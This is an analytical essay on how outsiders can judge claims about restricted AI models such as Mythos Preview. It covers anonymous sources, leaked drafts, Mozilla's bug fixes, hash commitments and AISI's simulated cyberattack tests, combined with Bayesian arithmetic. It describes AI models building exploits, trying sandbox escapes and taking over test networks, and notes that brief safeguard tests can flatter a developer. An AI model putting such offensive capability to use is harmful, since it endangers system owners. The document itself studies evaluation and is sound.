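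He allows exceptions, because a hearer who knows the subject may see that nobody could have come up with such a plausible claim without real knowledge. For example, a security engineer could run an exploit from an anonymous post, and if it worked, the author's name would hardly matter. She would have nothing to test if the post said only that a restricted model felt like a huge leap.

Details that nobody can check are much weaker evidence. Platformer's *Debunking the AI food delivery hoax that fooled Reddit* describes a hoax in which an anonymous poster pretended to be a whistleblower at a delivery company. He claimed, in specific and believable detail, that the company gave drivers a "desperation score" and stopped offering well-paid orders to those who would accept bad ones.

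### What accountability can silence

Karen Frost-Arnold, in *Trustworthiness and Truth*, objects to calls for more accountability online because the penalties that discourage false reports also discourage true ones. Her examples include people who report on Mexican drug cartels and Egyptian women who report street harassment, many of whom would say nothing if they had to give their names. Anonymity also protects people who point out others' mistakes. Even the threat of exposure can do harm. Surprising claims are the most likely to make others investigate, so people who need to stay hidden will avoid making them.

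An engineer at a partner company may be in a milder version of this position if she finds a restricted model disappointing but fears that her employer will lose early access. Suppose she would complain under her own name after 4% of bad tests and 0.1% of good ones, a likelihood ratio of 40. Anonymous complaints might appear after 30% of bad tests and 6% of good ones, a ratio of 5. A reader who initially thought a bad test 20% likely would raise that estimate to 91% after a signed complaint, but only to 56% after an anonymous one. However, a reader who ignored anonymous complaints would hear about only 4% of the bad tests.

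Goldberg and Frost-Arnold can both be right, because he is discussing how far to believe a given report and she is discussing how many true reports people will make. Outsiders should read anonymous criticism and give it some weight, but less than they would give the same criticism from a named source.

How much to discount anonymous testimony should depend on why the speaker is hiding. Paterson (2020), in *Sincerely, Anonymous*, notes that someone who conceals her name makes it harder for others to check her credentials or ask questions, and is responsible for that. But fear of retaliation may leave a whistleblower little choice, so her anonymity isn't a sign of bad faith. A critic of a powerful developer has an obvious reason to hide, while someone who posts only excitement has less reason, unless they are breaking a confidentiality agreement.

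### A name worth protecting

*Anonymity, Pseudonymity and Deliberation* (Moore, 2018) separates three aspects of anonymity, which people often treat as all or nothing: how hard it is to change names (durability), whether a writer's words follow her to her family and employer (connectedness), and whether an authority could secretly find out who she is (traceability). A lasting pseudonym is durable but not connected. Its owner can criticise a developer without risking her job, but she will lose her regular readers' trust if she keeps getting things wrong.

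Whether a pseudonym lasts may affect how people write. Moore, Fredheim and colleagues (2020), in *Deliberation and Identity Rules*, analysed more than 45 million comments on the Huffington Post's website. Until December 2013, users could easily post under several names. The site then began verifying new accounts through Facebook but still allowed pseudonyms, and in June 2014 it switched to Facebook names. The reasoning in the comments was most complex in the middle period, under lasting pseudonyms. It also became more complex among the 47,657 people who commented both before and after the first change, so the departure of trolls can't fully explain the difference.

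The researchers couldn't rule out other causes, such as changes in moderation, and a complex argument can still be wrong. A lasting pseudonym helps an outsider mainly because it comes with a record.

### Lucky records

An account can build a good record by luck. Suppose 1,000 accounts each make three predictions about new AI models, and each prediction has a 10% chance of coming true by guesswork. On average, one account will get all three right (1,000 × 0.1³ = 1). That account will look like an insider's, and people will share its posts.

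Suppose one of the 1,000 accounts belongs to an insider who is right 80% of the time. She has a 51% chance of getting all three predictions right, and on average one of the 999 guessers will do the same. An account with a perfect record is therefore only 34% likely to be hers. If it gets a fourth prediction right, that rises to 80%, so someone who has just discovered an impressive account would do well to wait for its next prediction.

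Hiding failures is an even easier way to look good. Someone who makes 20 such predictions by guessing and deletes the misses has a 32% chance of being left with at least three correct ones.

A fair track record includes the misses as well as the hits, and its predictions are dated and specific enough that the writer's friends and enemies would agree on whether each came true. The reader should also ask how likely each prediction was at the time, because anyone can correctly predict that a large AI company will release something this spring.

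### Three accounts

The account iruletheworldmo does badly by this standard. It became active on 3 August 2024 and gained over 14,000 followers in less than a week, according to TechBriefly (2024). It posted mainly about Strawberry, a rumoured OpenAI project. Herrman (2024), in *Screen Time*, quotes promises such as "You're about to taste agi" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do whatever people can) and "Tonight, we evolve." When the account announced that "tomorrow, everything changes", the blog I Like Kill Nerds (2024) took this to mean that GPT-5 might launch the next day.

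GPT-5 came out a year later, in August 2025. The other promises were so vague that their author could always deny they had failed. OpenAI did release a model in September 2024 that it had developed under the name Strawberry, but the press had reported on the project in July, before the account became active, so knowing about it required no inside information. Herrman concluded that the account's author didn't know anything.

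Many followers took the account seriously because Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had replied to it. Business Insider reports that Altman engaged with some of these influencers and encouraged the rumours with his own posts. His reply was poor evidence that the account had inside knowledge, because a chief executive who enjoys the publicity can safely joke with someone who knows nothing but might confirm a leak by replying to a real leaker.

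These posts come only from the account's first weeks. Before believing what it now says about a restricted model, readers should score its later predictions in the same way. Until then, they should give its claims a likelihood ratio close to 1.

Mowshowitz (thezvi) reports that Tenobrus, another pseudonymous account, correctly inferred on 2 April 2026 that Anthropic was using a stronger, unrevealed model to check open-source code for flaws. This was five days before the announcement of Mythos Preview. Tenobrus thought this use of the model explained an "undercover mode" in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Anthropic had just leaked the tool's source code by accident, as *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026) reported on 31 March.

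Anthropic's announcement bore out Tenobrus's main point, since the company had been running Mythos Preview on open-source code for several weeks. But much of the evidence for the inference was already public. In February, Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) had reported on the flaws that Opus 4.6 found in open-source code, and Anthropic had said it was using Claude to find and help fix such flaws. By 26 March, Anthropic had also confirmed that it was testing a more capable model. Tenobrus only had to infer that the new model was doing the checking.

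Suppose an informed observer would get this right 90% of the time and a guesser who read the news 50% of the time. The informed observer is then only 1.8 times as likely to be right as the guesser, compared with 9 times if the guesser had a 10% chance. Mowshowitz also described the prediction after the announcement, when he knew it was correct and had no reason to look for similar predictions that had failed.

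Still, Goldberg's objection applies least to pseudonymous claims like this one. Tenobrus drew a conclusion from evidence that others could examine, so readers could judge his reasoning without knowing who he was.

The account kalomaze was also commenting on public evidence, but overstated it at first. Mowshowitz quotes an April post in which kalomaze wrote that Mythos had apparently found a way for an ordinary web page to gain full access to a computer's kernel. Kalomaze added that three companies now had "a path to make computer security functionally fake."

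The claim came from a passage in Anthropic's technical account, which says Mythos Preview built the first part of a browser attack by itself. Anthropic's researchers then "worked with Mythos Preview to increase its severity", so the model didn't produce all of the attack alone. In one case, by Anthropic's account, the result was a web page that let an attacker write directly to the kernel of any visitor's computer.

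kalomaze later clarified that the work "wasn't fully autonomous end to end", though the human part looked "pretty thin". The same post explained that the claim didn't rest on the test that critics kept bringing up, in which the browser's sandbox was missing. The correction is a good reason to trust the account somewhat more in future, because many writers would have kept quiet and enjoyed the attention. But "pretty thin" is still a guess, since the passage doesn't say how many hours or hints the researchers contributed.

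Neither post was independent evidence of what Mythos Preview could do. Someone who had already read Anthropic's account should have given kalomaze's claim a likelihood ratio of 1.

### The leaked draft

On 26 March, Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities*, reported that Anthropic had left close to 3,000 unpublished files where anyone could find them. One was a draft blog post announcing a model called Claude Mythos. In it, Anthropic wrote that the model was "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities" and that it planned to give organisations early access so they could strengthen their software.

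The leaked draft gave outsiders much more evidence of who was behind it than a pseudonymous post making the same claims would have. Roy Paz of the security company LayerX and Alexandre Pauwels of the University of Cambridge had each located the material, and both let Fortune use their names. The draft was laid out as a web page, with headings and a publication date. Anthropic then confirmed that it was testing a new model, blamed "human error" for the leak, and described the files as early drafts.

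It seems unlikely that Anthropic staged the leak for publicity. The files included a document about an employee's parental leave and plans for a private retreat for chief executives. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model*, called the episode a significant security lapse, which is awkward publicity for a company about to offer the world help with security.

The draft was almost certainly genuine, but that proves only what Anthropic was preparing to say. Anthropic had written it for the public, so it lacked a common reason for trusting leaked documents, which is that the writers didn't expect outsiders to read them. Its boasts deserved no more trust than those in a press release. When Anthropic made similar claims on 7 April, they came from the same source and so didn't independently confirm the draft.

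The draft was more useful as evidence of Anthropic's plans. It shows that the company already intended a cautious release, starting with defenders, before anyone outside had reacted to the model. It also gives a less dramatic reason for limiting access, that the model was expensive to run.

Plans can change, however. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) describes two versions of the post that differ only in the model's name, Mythos in one and Capybara in the other. The Decoder relied on copies that had allegedly surfaced online and noted that they matched Fortune's reporting. The match is weaker evidence of authenticity than it seems, because a forger could have worked from Fortune's article.

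### Sources that a journalist vouches for

Goldberg describes how an anonymous claim can be about as credible as a signed one. An intermediary with a reputation to lose keeps the speaker's name secret and passes on only claims that seem well founded. Journalists do this when they quote unnamed sources. Readers can't punish the source for lying, but they can stop trusting the newspaper, so the newspaper has a reason to check the claim.

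A journalist can confirm that her source works for a partner company, and perhaps that he has used the restricted model, but she usually can't tell whether he ran a fair comparison. Her description of him therefore matters. If she calls him "an engineer who tested the model", readers know he had access, whereas "a person familiar with the matter" could be a lobbyist who only heard about the test.

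Unnamed sources are also hard to count. Suppose a newspaper quotes an unnamed source who would make a claim 60% of the time if it were true and 10% of the time if it were false. The report has a likelihood ratio of 6, so it raises the claim's probability from, say, 20% to 60%. A second newspaper then prints the same claim, citing an unnamed source. If the two sources are different people who judged independently, the probability rises to 90%. But if there is an even chance that both papers spoke to the same person, who would tell them both the same thing, the second report has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.5, so the probability rises to 69%.

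## Evidence that does not rest on anyone's word

A security engineer can confirm that an anonymous exploit works by running it, without knowing who wrote it. Outsiders can rarely check a claim about a restricted model this completely, but many reports include evidence they can partly check. The table ranks five kinds of evidence by how much trust they require, from least to most.

| Evidence | Example | What an outsider must still take on trust |
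|---|---|---|
| A result that anyone can verify | The origin of the seeds in US cryptographic standards | How the speaker got the result |
| A public patch or bug report | Mozilla's fixes to Firefox | What found the flaw, and often how serious it is |
| A sealed commitment, once opened | Anthropic's hashes of undisclosed flaws | What found the flaw, and what else the speaker sealed |
| A test by a body with access | AISI's simulated attacks | The tester's honesty and skill, and the conditions of the test |
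| A bare statement | "It feels like a huge leap" | Everything |

A commitment that nobody has opened yet belongs near the bottom of the table. One announcement can contain several kinds of evidence, so it helps to rank each claim separately.

### The seeds

In October 2026 Anthropic made an announcement that anyone could check in part, but the rest was a bare statement. It concerned elliptic curves, the mathematical objects behind many of the digital signatures that secure the web. The US standards agency NIST published a set of standard curves in 2000. Each is derived from an arbitrary number called a seed, and the National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied the seeds without explaining them. Some people suspected that the NSA had chosen them to give itself a secret way in. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) repeats the best explanation until then, that an NSA employee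 had made the seeds from a joke along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise".

Anthropic announced that an internal Claude model had found the real origin of the seeds. They came from an ordinary random number generator, started with the time on a computer's clock. Valsorda (2026) wrote his own program to check this, which he describes in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*. The program gives the generator a time in seconds, takes the output 20 bytes at a time, and tries each 20-byte number as a seed. If it starts from 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997, the 1,842nd number is the published seed of P-256, one of the most widely used curves.

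Luck can't explain the match. There are about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸ possible seeds. The years 1997 and 1998 contained 63 million seconds, and every match came within the first 7,026 numbers for its starting time, which makes about 440 billion candidates. A wrong recipe would have about 1 chance in 3 × 10³⁶ of producing a particular seed, and this recipe produces ten published ones. Even if Anthropic had tried a billion wrong recipes first, the match would still be conclusive. The seeds to be explained were also fixed in advance, because they had been public for 26 years and Valsorda had offered his bounty for their origin three years earlier.

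The program accepts eleven other seeds on the way to the ten published ones. They seem just as good, and nobody knows why the NSA skipped them. Valsorda suggests that the software of the time may have had a bug. Even if the NSA could choose freely among the times and the first 16 candidates for each, it had only about a billion options, too few to aim for a rare weak curve.

The match is much weaker evidence about the model, because the numbers would agree just as well if a person had thought of the clock. Valsorda credits ten Anthropic employees by name and doesn't mention a model. *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Faridi, 2026) reports that an employee gave the problem to a research version of Claude, which solved it in under 30 minutes. That is believable, but Valsorda's program can't confirm it. The employee also left the theory about the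 joke out of the problem given to Claude, which may have helped, since the theory was wrong.

The match can't reveal failed attempts either. A model that solves only 2% of famous old puzzles would have an 87% chance of solving at least one of 100, and that solution would be just as correct as one from a model that solved most of them.

Anthropic had given outsiders more evidence to check in July, when it announced that Mythos Preview had found mathematical weaknesses in HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and in a shortened version of AES, a standard cipher. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Anthropic published two papers and working code. The attack on a small version of HAWK should take under four hours on a 96-core server, so anyone who can rent one can try it. The AES attack needs too much data to run in practice, so specialists have to check the mathematics instead.

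The Next Web's *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms* reports that each result cost about $100,000. Anthropic said the model had largely done the research itself, with humans supplying direction and computing power. It also published some of the prompts, so readers can judge what "direction" meant. In the prompts Willison (2026) quotes, a researcher complains that models think the problem is impossible and "need a good amount of prompting", and refuses to let the model change targets. The model may well have supplied all the mathematics, but it needed a human to keep it working on the problem.

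### Mozilla's 423 fixes

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026. In 2025 it had usually fixed 20 to 30 a month, and in February and March 2026 it fixed 60 to 70. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* explains where the April bugs came from and puts 111 of them into three roughly equal groups, which the table shows as "about 37" each.

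| How the bug came to light | Fixes in April |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | About 37 |
| Other AI models in Mozilla's system | About 37 |
| Other methods, such as fuzzing (bombarding a program with random input) | About 37 |
| Reports from outside Mozilla | 41 |

Of the 271 bugs, Mozilla rated 180 high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low.

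Mozilla groups the bugs it finds itself, so the 271 bugs it attributed to Mythos Preview don't have separate entries in the CVE catalogue. For Firefox 150, it put those 271 bugs and 45 others into three CVEs, containing 154, 55 and 107 bugs. A sceptic who counted CVEs could in good faith have concluded that Mozilla was exaggerating a hundredfold, and industry-wide CVE counts can miss a surge like this for the same reason.

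Firefox's source code is public, so outsiders can read the fixes. Mozilla normally keeps detailed bug reports private for months to protect people who are slow to update, but it released twelve of these early, including reports on bugs that were 15 and 20 years old. Mozilla tried to cover different parts of the browser but called its selection "somewhat arbitrary". Its list doesn't show which model found which bug. The twelve reports are good evidence that AI models found some difficult bugs in Firefox, but a typical bug among the 271 may be less remarkable.

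There is little reason to doubt that the 271 vulnerabilities are real. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort, and Mozilla is unlikely to have asked them to work long days on false alarms. By contrast, the Mythos scan of curl found one vulnerability.

Mythos Preview's share of the credit is harder to determine. Mozilla's early experiments with models such as GPT-4 had produced too many false alarms to be practical. In early 2026, after fixing a first batch of bugs from Anthropic, Mozilla built its own harness. In it, a model writes and runs a test for each suspected bug and drops the ones it can't reproduce. Even with the public Opus 4.6, this harness found what Mozilla called "an impressive amount" of unknown vulnerabilities. Mozilla then used Mythos Preview in the same harness, and it credits the improvement to both better models and better harnesses.

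The rise from about 25 fixes a month to 423 therefore reflects a new harness and much human work as well as a new model. A comparison within Mozilla's system is more useful, because the models shared a harness. In April, Mythos Preview accounted for about 308 fixes and all other models for about 37. Opus 4.6 had started first and presumably found some of the easier bugs, which makes Mythos Preview's total more impressive. But Mozilla doesn't give the number of runs or the cost for each model. If it ran Mythos Preview eight times as much as the others, equally good models could have produced the same split.

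Suppose such a lopsided split was 80% likely if Mythos Preview was far better than public models at finding flaws, and 30% likely if it wasn't and Mozilla just used it more. The likelihood ratio is about 2.7, which would raise a reader's confidence that Mythos Preview was far better from 50% to 73%. The 30% is the estimate most open to dispute, and Mozilla could settle most of that dispute by publishing what it spent on each model.

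The Firefox figures are much weaker evidence about exploits, and the 180 high-severity bugs don't amount to 180 ways to attack the browser. Mozilla generally doesn't build exploits to see whether an attacker could use a bug. It rates a bug as high severity if ordinary behaviour, such as visiting a web page, can trigger it and the crash shows certain signs of danger, and then assumes that somebody could exploit it with enough effort. One such bug usually isn't enough to take over Firefox, because an attacker also has to escape from the sandbox that confines each website's code. Some of the twelve opened reports describe such escapes, but they assume the attacker has already used another bug to take control inside the sandbox.

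Mozilla also recorded what the models tried and failed to do, which announcements usually leave out. Human researchers had previously escaped the sandbox by tampering with certain shared objects in the browser's code, and Mozilla had responded by locking those objects. Its engineers saw in the logs that the models had tried the same method many times without success.

### Sealed commitments

Mozilla could publish its fixes because it controls its own software. When Anthropic finds flaws in other people's software, it publishes hashes that commit it to its findings while the maintainers repair the flaws.

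1. Anthropic writes a report on a flaw and keeps it secret.
2. It runs the report through a public formula that turns any document into a short code, the hash, and publishes the hash.
3. When it is safe to do so, it publishes the report.
4. Anyone can run the report through the same formula and see whether the hash matches.

Nobody can work backwards from the hash to a long report, and Anthropic cannot practically swap in a different report later. With the 224-bit hashes it used in April, finding two documents with the same hash would take around 5 × 10³³ attempts.

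Carlini and colleagues published 15 of these hashes with the announcement of Mythos Preview. The hashed documents included browser attacks, ways to take over Linux and FreeBSD machines, a way past a phone's lock screen, and flaws in cryptographic software. Carlini and colleagues promised to replace each hash with its document within Anthropic's 135-day limit. They also pointed out that a hash proves nothing about what is in the files, which "could be empty". Until Anthropic publishes the documents, the hashes are useful mainly because they would make a false claim easier to expose.

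Opened commitments can also mislead. A tipster could seal ten envelopes before a ten-horse race, each naming a different winner, and afterwards open only the right one. Readers can guard against this if they know how many envelopes were sealed, so a complete public list of commitments is much more useful than a few hashes scattered through a blog post.

Anthropic now keeps such a list for open-source software. On 2 November Anthropic (2026) listed 7,349 hashes, one for each finding it had reported or planned to report. If it withdraws a finding, the hash stays on the list with a note. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard*, each sealed record includes the flaw's location, the steps to reproduce it and Claude's severity rating at the time. If an outside firm later changes its rating, the page shows both the old and new ratings.

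The dates of the commitments are less secure than their contents. Anthropic takes each date from its own records, and the date can be earlier than the day Anthropic computed the hash or first listed it. Outsiders can fix this by keeping copies. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, posted the totals for 22 May to a public mailing list, when Anthropic had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities in 281 projects. By 2 November the totals had risen to 5,087 in 680 projects, but readers can still check the May figures without relying on Anthropic's records.

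A list of findings is useful as evidence only to the extent that the company is willing to open it. When 168 findings were nearing a 90-day deadline, the security company VulnCheck wrote that the following month would show whether the list was "a genuine commitment or just a footnote". By November, Anthropic had named about 95 of the 230 CVEs assigned to its findings. It said the others were still within their disclosure period or that the body responsible hadn't published them yet.

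Even a complete set of opened hashes wouldn't prove that all the findings mattered. Anthropic had sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without review by an outside firm, and warns that these may include false alarms. Maintainers had patched 629 of the 5,087, or about one in eight. The six firms Anthropic engaged confirmed 94.2% of the 6,376 findings they reviewed, but that figure includes bugs someone had already reported and bugs the maintainers are unlikely to fix. Anthropic describes the number of patches as a more reliable measure, though a slow one.

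The hashes also don't remove the problem of selection. In November's figures, Claude had rated 1,430 of the reviewed findings on the ledger high or critical, and the outside firms put 1,373 of them (96%) in one of those two categories. The May figure was 62.4%, but it covered everything the firms had assessed, including false alarms, whereas the November figure covers only findings that made it onto the ledger. Anthropic gives priority to serious flaws when it decides what to report, so many of the findings that the firms rejected or marked down are probably missing from the ledger. The model may also have become better at judging severity.

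### The AI Security Institute's tests

AISI could run Mythos Preview itself. It first tested the model on puzzles that require breaking into a system and retrieving a hidden piece of text. Before April 2025, no model could solve any of these puzzles at the expert level. AISI found that Mythos Preview solved the expert-level puzzles 73% of the time, averaged over five runs with up to 50 million tokens each.

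Such puzzles test one skill at a time, so AISI also built The Last Ones, the simulated company network that Mythos Preview took over in 3 of 10 attempts. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates it would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average and Opus 4.6 completed 16. Averages like these are more informative than a count of complete takeovers because they distinguish a model that nearly succeeds from one that fails at the start.

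The early checkpoint failed on a second network, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial site. AISI warned against concluding that the model couldn't attack industrial equipment, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office computers on the way and had hardly attempted to attack the industrial equipment.

AISI was also careful about the successes, noting that its networks had no defenders watching for intruders and few of the usual defensive tools, and that setting off alarms carried no penalty. It concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once it had a way in, but couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

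The same result can be strong evidence for one claim and weak evidence for another. AISI knows whether a model took over its network, so its report is close to proof that the model can take over a small, undefended one. The takeover is much weaker evidence that the model could get past a hospital's security team. If a model that could do so had a 90% chance of taking over AISI's network, and a model that couldn't had a 45% chance, the likelihood ratio is 2, and a prior of 20% rises only to 33%.

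The stronger April version later did better on both networks, as Shah reported. It completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, while every other model AISI had tested scored 0 of 10, according to Epoch AI. That gap could be luck. If Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were equally good and had three successes between them in 20 attempts, Mythos Preview would have all three about 11% of the time.

AISI has had to correct its forecasts more than its tests. In November 2025 it estimated that AI's ability to carry out cyberattacks was doubling every eight months. By February it had shortened this to 4.7 months, which raised the implied growth over a year from nearly threefold to nearly sixfold. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded even the faster trend, though it was unclear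 whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

### Testers who need permission

AISI designs its own tests and publishes its own results, but it can test a restricted model only if the developer provides the model. The developer may also decide which version testers receive, how long they have, which safeguards are on and what they can publish. These terms can differ between studies by the same tester. Anthropic removed nothing from METR's October review of misalignment but cut most of the key evidence from METR's November study of research speed.

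AISI's first results came from the early checkpoint, so they understated the capabilities of the model that Anthropic's partners were using. Testers can prevent much of this confusion by stating which version they tested and when they received it.

Tests that are short or use little compute also tend to underrate a model. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt on its networks, and Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached that limit. The weakness in HAWK took 60 hours to find, so a tester with only an afternoon would have missed it. If a model completes an attack in one attempt out of ten, a tester who makes only five attempts has a 59% chance of seeing only failures.

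If the question is whether a model is dangerous, success in a hurried test is therefore still convincing, while failure proves little. A tester who gets past a model's safeguards in an hour has likewise shown that they are weak, but one who fails in an hour has told outsiders very little, and the developer can still advertise the result. A developer that wants to look safe has reason to keep both kinds of test short, and one that wants its model to look powerful has reason to give capability testers all the time they need.

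Some tests divide the work between the developer and outsiders. In the test on 41 Chrome flaws, Anthropic ran its own models and the test's creators verified the results. They could check without trusting Anthropic that each exploit worked, but they couldn't tell from a working exploit how many attempts came before it. To confirm a success *rate*, outside testers need to run the model themselves or see a log of every run.

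## Combining the reports: two worked cases

Outsiders almost never see a log of every run, so they usually have to form a view from an announcement, some partner statements, a few tests and several arguments about these. They can combine this evidence using Bayes' rule if they take the steps in a sensible order.

1. State the claim, with enough detail that later evidence could show it to be false.
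2. Set a prior from evidence that predates the reports, such as the recent trend.
3. Group the reports that share a source, or that a single mistake could make wrong together.
4. Give each group one likelihood ratio.
5. Multiply the prior odds by all the ratios.
6. Change the doubtful numbers and see how far the answer moves.

The third step does the most to prevent overconfidence, and it is easiest before anyone has assigned numbers to the individual reports. If two groups of reports are still partly connected, the likelihood ratio for the second should be conditional on the first.

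### Multiplying and averaging

Another way to combine views is to average them. Statisticians call this linear pooling:

pooled probability = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*p*ₙ,

where each *p* is one person's probability and the weights *w* add up to 1. Someone who trusts one adviser twice as much as another gives them weights of two-thirds and one-third.

Averaging works well when people have seen much the same evidence but judged it differently. Suppose three analysts have read the same documents about a model and put the probability of a claim at 30%, 45% and 60%. The average, 45%, is a reasonable summary. Multiplying would be a mistake because it would count the documents three times.

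Averaging people's estimates is a poor method when each person has separate evidence. Suppose three testers all start at 20%, each runs a separate test, and each ends at 60%. The average is 60%, the same as after a single test. But each test has a likelihood ratio of 6, so together they multiply the odds by 216 and raise the probability from 20% to 98%. An average can never exceed the highest individual estimate, however much evidence the group has.

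The result of averaging also depends on whether readers average before or after updating on a report. If one reader is at 10% and another at 90%, their average is 50%, and a report with a likelihood ratio of 9 raises that to 90%. If both readers update on the report first, they move to 50% and 99%, and their average is only about 74%.

An outsider often can't tell what evidence an opinion is based on. Averaging the opinions is then safer, because it at least can't turn one rumour into near certainty.

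### But the numbers are invented

Most of the ratios in these calculations are guesses, and multiplying them can make a result like "94%" look like a measurement when it isn't one. Someone who wants to reach 90% can also always find ratios that get there.

However, a reader who avoids numbers still has to guess. Anyone who calls the partners' praise "strong evidence" has judged how likely that praise would be if the claim were false, but the phrase makes the judgement hard for others to check or dispute. With numbers, two people who disagree about Mythos Preview may find that they disagree only about the Firefox evidence. Numbers also make it obvious when someone has counted the same experiment five times.

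Writing the ratios down before multiplying them helps, as does reporting a range. If a conclusion holds under every change a reasonable critic would make to the ratios, it doesn't depend on the exact guesses. Otherwise, the evidence leaves the matter open.

### Mythos Preview in June 2026

By June, outsiders had enough evidence to try this on Anthropic's two main claims. The first is that the April version of Mythos Preview was at least three months ahead of the trend at building exploits. The second is that this version would find at least 50% more real flaws than the best public model of early April, given the same code and budget. Both get prior odds of 1 to 4, because most new models stay fairly close to the trend.

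The ratios in the table are illustrative. A ratio of 1 means that the evidence has little bearing on that claim.

| Evidence | Ratio, exploits | Odds so far | Ratio, finding flaws | Odds so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | | 1:4 | | 1:4 |
| Anthropic's announcement | 2 | 1:2 | 2 | 1:2 |
| Partners, as one group | 2 | 1:1 | 2 | 1:1 |
| AISI's tests | 4 | 4:1 | 1 | 1:1 |
| New exploit benchmarks | 4 | 16:1 | 1 | 1:1 |
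| Firefox | 1 | 16:1 | 2 | 2:1 |
| curl | 1 | 16:1 | 0.5 | 1:1 |
| AISLE's experiments | 1 | 16:1 | 0.9 | 0.9:1 |
| **Probability** | | **94%** | | **47%** |

Besides the partners' launch-day praise, Epoch AI records that Palo Alto Networks said the new models did a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks, and that Amazon's cloud division found Mythos Preview better than earlier models. Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks both noticed that the model could chain minor bugs into a serious exploit. These statements get a single ratio of 2 because the partners had similar free access and reasons to stay on good terms with Anthropic.

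Epoch AI also counts Mozilla as a partner. Firefox has its own row here, so the partners' row has to leave Mozilla out.

Epoch AI's index has no row because it draws largely on evidence already in the table. It includes AISI's puzzles and simulated networks, both new exploit benchmarks, and XBOW's web test. Adding a row for the index would count these results twice.

The two ratios of 4 are lower than the results alone might justify because Anthropic ran its own models in the test on 41 Chrome flaws, and because a model could do well both in that test and at AISI without being as effective against a defended system.

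Now suppose a reader counts the eleven launch partners separately, at 2 each. Their combined ratio is 2¹¹, or 2,048, and the odds that the model was much better at finding flaws rise from 0.9:1 to about 920:1. This change alone would outweigh all the other evidence in the table, and it would take ten more disappointing results like curl's to bring the odds back down. The correlation formula gives a more sensible upper figure. With a correlation of 0.5, the eleven partners are worth 1.8 independent ones, so their combined ratio is about 3.6 and the probability is 62%.

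Other changes affect the two claims very differently.

| Change | Exploits | Finding flaws |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 47% |
| Prior of 5% | 77% | 16% |
| Prior of 50% | 98% | 78% |
| Ignore the announcement and the partners | 80% | 18% |
| Treat curl as a hard case (0.9) | 94% | 62% |
| Count eleven partners separately | 99.99% | 99.9% |

The probability of the exploit claim stays well above 50% throughout. To bring it down to 50%, a sceptic would have to give no weight to Anthropic or its partners and also halve the ratios for both sets of tests. Earlier, the narrower claim that the model routinely wrote exploits where Opus 4.6 almost always failed had a prior of 5%, and Anthropic's exploit counts had a ratio of 30. Using those two figures here would give 98%.

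The claim about finding flaws remains uncertain. The earlier estimated ratios were 3 for Anthropic's vaguer claim, 4 for XBOW's praise, 2.7 for Firefox and 0.4 for curl. If XBOW represents all the partners, these give a probability of 74%. But they applied to the looser claim that the model was "far better" at finding flaws, which didn't specify an equal budget. The ratios in the table are lower because the partners and Mozilla may have found more flaws simply by searching more.

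### Epoch AI's verdict and later evidence

Epoch AI reached the same assessment on 11 June, confident about exploits but unsure about finding flaws on a fixed budget. This agreement is some reassurance that the arithmetic is right, but it isn't more evidence about the model, because both assessments rest on the same reports.

The exact wording of the claim matters here too. The 90% interval for Mythos Preview's lead was 3 to 13 months, so there was only about a 5% chance that the lead was under three months. If "large" had meant at least six months, the claim would have been much less certain.

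From 1 July, the public could use Fable 5, which has the same underlying model as Mythos 5. Mythos 5 was only modestly better than Mythos Preview at security tasks. On a test by the security company Irregular that simulates complete attacks, Mythos 5 succeeded 36.7% of the time, compared with 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 16.6% for Opus 4.8. Without Fable 5's safeguards, which block the tasks in dispute, public access might have settled the argument about Mythos Preview. Users could confirm that Fable 5 was good at ordinary work, but that is weak evidence about whether Mythos Preview was unusually good at exploits.

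Later evidence about finding flaws mildly favours Anthropic. The dozens of vulnerabilities found in curl after the May scan suggest that its remaining flaws were hard to find, so the curl ratio should probably be closer to 0.9 than 0.5. The thousands of findings on Anthropic's public list, and the attack on HAWK, show that its models can find real weaknesses. But few people still doubted that, and neither result includes a comparison with a public model on the same problem and budget. A reader whose estimate was 47% in June might raise it to 55% or 60% by December.

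### An open case: the cryptography findings

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. In their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the companies don't name any algorithm, and they withhold their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They say the weaknesses are mathematical and "aren't an immediate threat to the public". Outsiders can't run the models or read the results.

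The statement came at the end of a confusing week. On 30 November, Anthropic had published a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind NIST's new post-quantum standards, which are meant to resist future quantum computers. On 2 December, the NSA told operators of the most sensitive US networks to move to those standards faster, citing private disclosures by AI companies. Bitcoin fell sharply. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the statements of 5 December as a coordinated attempt by the companies and the government to calm people down.

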